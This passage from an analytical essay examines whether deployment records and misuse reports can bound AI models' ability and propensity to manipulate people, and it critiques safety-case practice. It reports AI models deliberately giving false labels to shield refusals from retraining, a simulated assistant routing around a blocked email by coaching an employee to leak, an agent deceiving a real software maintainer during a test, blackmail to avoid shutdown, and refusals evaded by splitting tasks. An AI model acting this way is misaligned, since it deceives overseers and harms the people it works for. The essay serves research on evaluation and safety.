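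The exchange also suggests that a model's success may depend as much on its position as on its eloquence. A 15-minute conversation with a stranger mainly tests eloquence. If success depends mostly on trust and control over information, a model that performs poorly in such a test could still succeed with someone who relies on it every day.

### Whether a reason to act raises attempts

Most of this matters only if a model would try to manipulate people. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes simulations in which models had a reason to act against the people they worked for.

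In the cleanest test, a model read transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The first model had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct answer was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told it that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. An honest label would then help remove a refusal the model might approve of. In the reversed version, they told it that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts instead.

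| Model | Wrong labels when honesty would weaken the refusal | Wrong labels when honesty would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this, since in it the models acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label to protect it. A false label misleads whoever relies on it, even though it doesn't manipulate a particular person. An evaluator who saw only the reversed version would have thought Opus 4.8 rarely gives false labels, but its rate was more than twenty times higher in the other version.

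When the researchers made the instructions stricter by stating that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

Another simulation was closer to the insider scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted misuse. It told the leadership, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, it then listed employees who might help, including Jenny, a junior researcher it described as "scared but possibly willing to act". Atlas gave Jenny the evidence and promised to support her if she acted. It also helped her word an innocent-looking question to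 researchers at other companies, which she posted.

It is debatable whether Atlas manipulated Jenny. The evidence was real within the simulation, and Atlas warned her about the risks and told her it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. But it had earned her trust by helping her with an earlier problem, it knew what she was afraid of, and it needed her to do something it couldn't do itself. Another AI model played Jenny, so we can't tell whether a real junior researcher would have agreed.

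Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this kind of coaching because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. They did count how often models themselves sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, and each of the other twelve models did so once or not at all. A model that never did so in 20 runs might still do it up to about 14% of the time in this scenario.

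These results also weaken the ceiling on propensity that a company calculates from its records. In an earlier example, an invented company could conclude that its chatbot attempted manipulation in at most 150 conversations per million. But a chatbot that tried *every time* it had a strong reason would stay below that ceiling if such reasons arose in fewer than 150 conversations per million. If the company then used the same model in its research department, such reasons might arise much more often, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

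The simulations don't measure how often models would behave this way at work, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures. They also chose the transcripts for the labeling test from subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower rates for other companies' models (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro) don't show that those models are more honest in general.

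Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in an older scenario where a model could use it to avoid being shut down. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model used blackmail about 7% of the time.

### An attempt on a real person

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had set several models a difficult cybersecurity challenge. To measure their full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents acted outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions.

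In the most serious case, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code and deceived him about who was asking. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

This happened in a test, not in ordinary deployment. The public can't use the models in the form that AISI tested, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although it sometimes went beyond those means even when they would have worked. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person.

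Experts disagree about how to interpret the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that the agents were doing roughly what people had built and asked them to do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorized. Both views fit the idea that attempts depend heavily on the situation. A difficult goal and access to real people were enough to make a model attempt deception, which it might never do while answering a customer's questions.

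We can infer very little from the maintainer's refusal about how often such attempts would work. Attempts that succeed 95% of the time still fail 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%. To show that the rate was below about 10%, we would need 29 independent failures in a row, all against similar people.

The maintainer also had help from an outsider. SC Media reports that this person had warned him about the code and that the agent tried to discredit the outsider. Colleagues inside a company might give similar warnings, but only if they could see the model's requests. Someone who gets the same request in a private conversation with an assistant she has trusted for a year may have nobody to warn her.

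## Whether scammers and propagandists supply the missing effort

Some users, unlike ordinary customers, have a reason to make a chatbot manipulate people. Romance scammers want their targets' savings, propagandists want to sway elections, and the makers of companion apps want people to keep chatting. These users can instruct a model to manipulate people rather than wait for it to try by accident.

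A defender of the invented company could use scammers and propagandists to make a strong objection. She might say that nearly every conversation with a target in a scammer's account is an attempt at manipulation, so we no longer have to guess the attempt rate. The scammer also wants the model's best work because he earns nothing when it fails, and he can try hundreds of prompts and keep the ones that make money. Criminals and governments have had capable models for years. If all this effort has achieved little, she could argue, the simplest explanation is that the models aren't very good at manipulating people.

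Records of misuse could even put an upper limit on how well a model can manipulate, which records of ordinary use couldn't. Suppose a scammer's chatbot approaches 3,000 separate people and none of them pays. By the rule of three, we could be 95% confident that its success rate with such people was below 0.1%.

For misuse by scammers and propagandists to show that AI models can't manipulate people well, these misusers must have achieved little, and we must be able to see most of their successes. They must also have used nearly all of the models' ability to manipulate, against targets like those in the safety case.

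### What influence operations have achieved

AI companies publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. Some ran scams or hacked computers, and others ran influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models and targeted audiences on six continents.

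Both companies rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table lists six operations that the companies described between June and October 2026.

| Operation | Main use of the AI model | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticizing US data centers and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Category One |
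| A French advertising agency's 70 fake news sites | News articles | Category Two |
| A fake Israeli think tank run from Russia | Posts promoting its website | Low Category Three |
| A pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Category Four |
| Iranian operators posing as seven journalists | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | Category Four |
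| A Russian-run research center in Latin America | Mostly internal reports | Category Five |

Many of these results support the objection. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that most of the Chinese posts drew little or no observable engagement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the fake think tank's posts had few views. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with them.

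AI helped these operators write more and sound less foreign, but this seems to have had little effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that influence operators used AI for research, writing and translation, with no breakthrough in what they could do.

But an operation's reach depended mostly on how it distributed its content. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI rated this effort Category Four but the same operators' social media posts Category Two. The Latin American research center was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that it probably led politicians in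 several countries to comment in public. Yet its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign content. So the operation with the widest reach was among those that relied least on AI to persuade people.

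Another limit of the Breakout Scale is that it measures how far content traveled, not whether readers changed their minds. Even a good article persuades nobody if it is on a site that nobody visits. In the persuasion experiments with volunteers, by contrast, every participant talked to the model.

One operation in Anthropic's report did use a model in conversation. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The operators also drew up psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This is much closer to manipulation than a batch of slogans, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it changed anyone's opinions or actions. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because of where its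 content spread, so the rating doesn't show whether it influenced anyone.

### What scammers have achieved

Scammers who use AI have probably had more than a little success. One group used ChatGPT to run a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, and OpenAI thinks it probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Another group, apparently in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate messages, write conversations and manage fake identities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that its members may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and that their messages mentioned individuals who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify those losses. In both cases, it's unclear how many victims would have paid without AI.

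In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. From late 2024 they asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers mostly used it to polish or translate messages and to draft replies, which they pasted into the chat. No one reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

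To find out whether AI could build trust by itself, the researchers had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. The participants thought both were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave the agent a life story and daily summaries of earlier chats. Their software broke up the agent's long messages, added typos and delays, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

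These percentages represent about ten and four people, so the AI's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to two-thirds. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers often have months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Still, it would be hard to argue from this experiment that the AI was bad at gaining people's trust, and the models it tested are now old.

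Anthropic's report describes a phishing campaign in which attackers tricked people into giving them access to accounts and obtained mail from at least eight organizations. The attackers, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI to research targets, set up websites, send emails and watch for people who fell for them. But the technique exploited genuine sign-in systems, so the software may have mattered more than the wording of the emails. Anthropic also doesn't say how many emails the attackers sent, so we can't calculate a success rate.

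The makers of companion apps have had some success too, since manipulative farewells kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

### How refusals weaken the attempts

Even a determined operator may get much less from a model than the model could provide, because it refuses part of the work. In the Central African operation, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also objected to a dossier meant to defame a Malaysian politician, and the operators negotiated milder wording. Both operations continued despite the refusals, but their content was a compromise between what the operators wanted and what Claude would write.

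Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, measured how often models agree to such requests. Working with the research organization FAR.AI, they told each model to persuade a user of a claim, such as "You should abduct individuals for ransom." Another model played the user, and a third judged whether the replies contained an attempt to persuade. The test covered 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to terrorism. Several leading models often complied even on clearly harmful topics. The cautious Claude Opus 4 still made an attempt in about 30% of the worst cases.

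The results had changed a great deal by February 2026. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier Gemini Pro releases had also varied widely, with no overall trend towards refusal.

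The GPT and Claude models almost certainly didn't lose their ability to persuade in those months. But a propagandist who switched to a newer version might have got far less help with extreme content and concluded that AI was useless for it. Even a single model can comply more or less often depending on its settings. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of clearly harmful topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length.

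Gemini may have become both more willing to persuade and better at it. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater propensity to manipulate than earlier models, but found no clear evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

An attacker who can retrain a model can remove most of its refusals. When Kowal and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on harmful examples, it almost never refused to persuade people on harmful topics. Attackers who can't retrain a model often hide their purpose or split a task across several sessions. Claude mostly refused an Iranian hacker's direct requests for malicious software, but the hacker had more success by breaking the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. These tactics may work less well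 for manipulation, because a model that doesn't know the aim, the target or the earlier messages can't plan around them.

Refusals matter much less in romance scams, since most messages look like ordinary friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues needed only one added sentence to stop their agent from admitting it was an AI, and three common safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. The objector could therefore call romance scams the fairest test of what models can do, but they also provide some of the best evidence that AI-assisted manipulation works.

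### Why scammers may not want a model's best work

Scammers want to make money, which doesn't necessarily require the most persuasive AI. According to the insiders, the main obstacle to automating romance-baiting was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than running a model. Scammers could have kept using the workers even if the AI was better at gaining trust. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do might spend hundreds of dollars on one conversation, but a scammer would do so only if he expected to get more back.

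Operators also don't always use the best models. None of the influence operations or scams in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. A Chinese police operation that targeted the government's critics planned to rely partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the operation involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Some operators combine several models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so a poor result can't always be attributed to a single model.

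Scammers' methods were often basic. Most of the workers described by Gressel and colleagues pasted text between ChatGPT and a messaging app, and fewer than 35% of the insiders mentioned more advanced experiments such as shared collections of successful prompts. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money, so the scammers' results show little about how well an AI could handle that stage.

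The objector might answer that competition will correct this, because if AI were much better than human scammers, some gang would automate its conversations and outdo the others. This is reasonable, and it may already be happening. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 characters. In two weeks, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had been promised human matches. The company hired real people mainly for things Claude couldn't do, such as video calls.

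In interviews that ended in 2025, Gressel and colleagues heard of no fully automated romance scam. Inferring from this that AI couldn't sustain such conversations would have been wrong within about a year. Competition may make misuse records more informative as automation spreads, but scammers will still develop only the abilities that make them money.

### Successes that nobody sees

AI companies often see an operation being prepared but not its results. Anthropic says it loses sight of operations once they go live and then relies on public information and other companies' data. Google Threat Intelligence Group hadn't found any online trace of the content that influence operators made with Google's tools. That content may have failed, or it may have circulated without anyone recognizing it. Companies see even less of an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

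Bans can also make a model look less persuasive than it is. Anthropic stopped several influence operations before they had built an audience, which may be the only reason their reach was small. Operators who avoid detection may be better at manipulation than those who get caught. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't a random sample.

In the dating-app case, Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Someone who reviewed the chats one by one could have read thousands without recording a successful scam.

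Some operators make the opposite error and exaggerate their success. CNA reports that the Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they'd had nothing to do with them. Internal reports also used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' effectiveness, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Neither the AI company nor the operator is a reliable judge of the result, so a better estimate would need evidence from the victims or their banks.

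### Different targets and aims

Scammers choose their targets carefully. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that often approached people by replying to golf posts from American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that scammers dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts. If a model failed even with the lonely and trusting people who remained, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was bad at romance scams. It would be weaker evidence that the model couldn't manipulate an engineer who had come to trust it over a year of work, especially if the engineer only had to give it access to a file.

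Propagandists usually want to influence many people slightly. If an operation using an AI model fails to attract readers to a fake newspaper, that failure is weak evidence about how well the model could persuade one person who is already listening.

### What misuse can limit and what it can prove

With better records, the objection could support a real upper limit. If the police seized all of a scam company's chats and accounts, they would know how many people its chatbot had approached and how many had paid, without relying on victims to complain. If 3,000 people had received messages and none had paid, the 0.1% limit would be sound.

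The result would apply to that model with its safeguards, used by that company for that kind of scam at that time. It might not hold if the scammers found a model that refused less often, or gave the same one a memory and a believable life story, as Gressel and colleagues did. A regulator could use the result to estimate the danger from similar scammers over the next few months. To set a limit on the full-effort success rate, the regulator would also need to know how close the scammers had come to the best the model could do.

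Public threat reports support only a looser limit because their records are less complete. They still make it unlikely that the models available by late 2026 let ordinary propagandists win large audiences just by producing more text. If AI had given many operators that ability, at least some of their fake news sites would probably have become popular enough for outsiders to notice.

Successful misuse can be better evidence of ability than accidental harm. A chatbot that harms an ordinary user may only have been agreeing with her. In a scam, the instructions often show what the operator wanted the model to achieve, and a payment shows that the victim complied. Suppose 500 of the 25,000 dating-app users had paid for more messages because Claude convinced them that its characters were real. Claude would have succeeded with at least 2% of them using a simple role-playing prompt, and its success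 rate with similar people at full effort would be at least as high.

Anthropic doesn't say how many users paid. An investigator would also have to exclude those who would have paid anyway and those whom a real person convinced on a video call. The Indonesian and Cambodian scams are even harder to interpret, because human scammers worked alongside ChatGPT and may have done most of the persuading.

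## What a safety case may claim from deployment records

To claim in a safety case that a model cannot manipulate people, a company needs evidence of what the model achieves at full effort. Dassanayake and colleagues describe the evidence they would want for a model used inside the company that built it. Their requirements also suit public chatbots, but a deployment record meets hardly any of them. The record has other uses in a safety case that are easier to defend.

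### Tests of inability

The most direct test is to have the model try to manipulate real people in situations like those of its planned use. Dassanayake and colleagues think that realistic tests of manipulation, unlike many other tests of dangerous abilities, need human participants. They recommend comparing the model with human manipulators. Developers usually train models not to manipulate, so evaluators must first overcome that training. They can use a version of the model that follows instructions but hasn't learned to refuse harmful ones, train the model further to manipulate, or search for prompts that get past its refusals. They also need to test the model in many settings and on many kinds of people.

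Evaluators can also test whether a model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three: situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). For example, a model that doesn't know which employees can reach its files would struggle to choose a target. This indirect evidence is weaker because it works only if the evaluators have thought of every route to manipulation. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. Better tools added later may also make up for a weakness, so the pass mark has to leave a margin.

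Both kinds of test fail if the model is sandbagging. Evaluators can check for this by varying the setting and the signs of monitoring, and seeing whether the model does better when it seems not to detect any monitoring. They can also add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, but one that is hiding an ability may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that such checks can't yet give complete assurance. They also point out that deceiving evaluators about an ability to manipulate is itself a form of manipulation.

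In ordinary deployment, nobody tells the model to manipulate people, removes its refusals or checks whether it is holding back.

### How many failures the threshold requires

As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To see what this takes, suppose the true success rate is exactly 0.1%. One attempt then fails with probability 0.999, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence, that probability must be no more than 1%, so

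*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603.

The evaluators therefore need about 4,600 failures in a row on every task. Looser limits need far fewer:

| Limit on the success rate | Failures in a row for 95% confidence | Failures in a row for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Establishing the 0.1% limit at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 attempts per task if the model never succeeds, and about 6,600 if it succeeds once. Ten tasks with no successes would therefore take about 46,000 people, if each person took part once. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies of Gemini had 10,101 participants in total.

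The threshold also makes sense only for things that people almost never do without manipulation, such as telling a stranger their password. It doesn't suit opinions, which many people change anyway. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, 31% of those who only read cards switched sides. To show that a chatbot adds less than 0.1 percentage points to a rate of about 30%, researchers would need roughly 2.3 million people in each of two groups, even if both groups switched at exactly the same rate.

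Passing the test might still not be enough. Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million per year as an example of an acceptable risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. If one successful manipulation were enough to let the model do this, a model with a 0.1% success rate could make only one attempt every thousand years without exceeding that risk. A company that passed the test would therefore also have to show that attempts are very rare, or that something else would stop them.

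### Whether inability was a safe assumption in 2025

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety cases for the models of that time could rely on inability arguments. By their own standard, this was only an expectation, because nobody had yet tested models on attacks against their developers.

Models were already succeeding on simpler tasks. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders with money at stake at talking people into both right and wrong quiz answers. Such a model would have been very unlikely to stay below 0.1% on that kind of task. Their 2025 view therefore depended on advanced attacks being much harder than simple ones, which was plausible but untested.

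Later evidence makes the assumption harder to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues' models out-persuaded champion debaters, and Gressel and colleagues' agent gained strangers' trust within a week. Anthropic's Atlas picked out a likely helper among its simulated colleagues, and an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test tried to deceive a real person. None of this shows that a model could persuade an engineer to hand over its weights. But a company that claimed inability today would have to explain why a model that can do so many parts of this task would fail at the whole task 999 times in 1,000.

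An indirect argument was somewhat stronger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testers' finding that the model was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company still thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was bad at avoiding notice and at understanding its own situation. It had solved only one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. This argument is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it would not apply to a newer model that passes those tests.

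### What a deployment record can support

A single success in a deployment record disproves the claim that a model could never manipulate anyone, and a few successes can disprove a claim about its success rate if we know roughly how many attempts there were. Suppose investigators seize a scammer's chat logs and find that his chatbot approached 50 people and manipulated two of them into sending money. If the true success rate were 0.1%, this would happen in only about one in 800 sets of 50 people. A company that had set its threshold at 0.1% could no longer claim that its model was below it, at least for people like those.

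A record can also support a limited claim about propensity, given evidence that attempts tend to work and that the company would notice the results. It can also show when the company needs to review its safety case. Suppose the company has claimed that its true rate is at most three recorded cases per million conversations. If it then records seven in the next million, that is evidence against the claim, since a rate of three would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. Sometimes one case is enough for a review. If a chatbot followed a plan to manipulate a user over several weeks, the company should test it again, however rare such cases are.

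The second invented company, which recorded no cases in a million conversations, might have put this in its safety case:

> We have held 1,000,000 conversations without a recorded case of harmful manipulation. Our chatbot is therefore unable to manipulate people.

It could defend this instead:

> From 1 April to 30 June 2026, version 4.2 of our chatbot held 1,000,000 conversations with adult customers of our online shop. Its standard instructions and content filter were in place throughout. We recorded no harmful manipulation. Based on interviews with a random sample of customers, we assume we record at least one in ten successful cases. If that assumption is right and the conversations were independent, we are 95% confident that the rate of successful harmful manipulation under these conditions is at most 30 per million conversations. We make no claim about how well the model could manipulate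 people, or about other versions, users or uses.

The new claim is longer and less reassuring, but a regulator can use it. At a million conversations a quarter, it allows for up to 120 harmed customers a year, and she can decide whether that is acceptable. If she thinks the company records only one case in a hundred, she can substitute that rate and get a limit of 300 per million. If the company replaces version 4.2, she knows the figure no longer applies.

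To add a limit on attempts, the company would also need experimental evidence of how often they succeed with customers like these.

### The conditions of a clean record

Under the international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, a manufacturer may treat a component as "proven in use" and rely on its good operating history in place of some other evidence. But the component must have a narrow, clearly specified function, and its earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or very close to them. The history counts only for periods when people reliably detected and reported failures.

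A pressure valve can meet these conditions, but a general-purpose chatbot does not, because it has no narrow function, its users bring it new situations every day, and successful manipulation often goes unreported.

The Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when conditions change. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions (1996), the new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. No Ariane 4 flight had tested the software at such speeds. Similarly, a shop's chatbot may have a clean record because no customer gave it a reason to manipulate anyone.

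Even under unchanged conditions, a clean record is weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to think. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini analyzed failure-free operation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and a program then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *u* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *u*), or only 50% for another *t* hours.

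By the same reasoning, a chatbot with a million clean conversations has an even chance of getting through the next million without a recorded case. We could be 95% confident of no recorded case only for about the next 53,000 conversations. Other starting assumptions would give other figures, and a company with good independent evidence could justify a more favorable one. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they argued that testing alone could not demonstrate such reliability.

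### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name of an engineering method without much of its substance. An aircraft is safe to fly, they say, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. In their view, many AI safety cases amount to saying that the developer looked for problems before release and found none. An argument from a clean deployment record is similar, except that the developer also found no problems after release.

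They also object to a proposed AI safety case that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The invented company makes the same mistake when it concludes directly from the lack of recorded cases that its model is unable to manipulate people.

Feakins and colleagues instead want a safety case that begins during development and continues until the company retires the system. One tool for this is a hazard log, a running list of possible sources of harm and what the company has done about each. A developer who planned to reward a chatbot for users' approval could enter the risk that it would learn to flatter them, along with a test for flattery. OpenAI had no such test when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and a log might have prompted someone to create one.

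This advice seems more useful for reducing a model's propensity to manipulate than its ability. A developer can avoid rewards that encourage manipulation, but the ability to persuade probably comes largely from general skill with language and facts, which no developer wants to remove. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on AI systems this complex. Their criticism is still a good reason not to base a safety case on a clean deployment record alone.

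### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its policy on severe risks in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company still describes this threshold as exploratory. The main change for manipulation in the 2026 version is that it recommends stricter security for the weights of any model that reaches the threshold.

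To decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold, Google DeepMind relied mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Like Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the experiment gave a model a persuasive goal and manipulative techniques to use, and compared it with cards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not reliably better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold. The company separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques.

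The company did not use deployment records as a substitute for this test. But the test measures whether Gemini could manipulate people enough to cause severe harm, whereas Dassanayake and colleagues propose testing whether a model can manipulate people at all. At most 421 participants talked to the manipulative Gemini. Even if it had failed with all of them, the company could have been 99% confident only that its success rate was below about 1.1%. The company elicited manipulation with instructions and did not mention extra training to make the model more manipulative. King says future research will cover audio, video, images and models that can act on their own.

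Google DeepMind gives field evidence a larger role once a model has reached a threshold. When the company decides whether the model's safeguards are strong enough, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models of that ability. If attempts have been rare, the safeguards can be weaker. This is a sensible use of field evidence about propensity, but the first model to reach a new level of ability has no such history, and a record from weaker models may be misleading. The company also says it may revise its safety cases in response to incidents after release.

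Google DeepMind does use real-world experience to judge capability in one area. To assess whether its models can speed up AI research, it may look at how much they have sped up its own. It explains that in most cases other people may try much harder than its evaluators did to bring out a model's abilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. If that is right, the company's own record comes close to showing what its models can do for AI research when people try their hardest. No company could make the same claim about manipulation using the records of a chatbot that answers customers' questions and has no instructions to manipulate them.

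In Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI welcomes the 2026 revision but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgment. That criticism seems fair for a threshold as vague as the one for manipulation.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. It did not stop because the models were poor persuaders, as recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

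Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and must have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new (nobody could cause it in that way without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI excluded persuasion from this scheme. That is understandable, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly, although a large fraud or a stolen model might be hard to undo.

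In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Monitoring of deployed models has thus partly replaced a required test of their ability to persuade. OpenAI does not claim that its investigations show its models to be bad at persuasion, but a reader who sees only the threat reports could easily draw that conclusion, because the framework no longer provides a persuasion score to compare with them.

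The framework contains a good argument against relying on the deployment record. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even if they have never happened. Manipulation also appears elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI studies, but doesn't formally track, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving up access or information. A company that tests for this properly will have to test some kinds of manipulation.

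In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for further research under the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of models that had received further training. Such training is one of the main ways to find out how much a model could do.

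Some of these questions may come up again under European law. Frontier Risk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks meant to meet their obligations in California and the EU, and the EU's code of practice explicitly covers manipulation.

### The EU's code of practice

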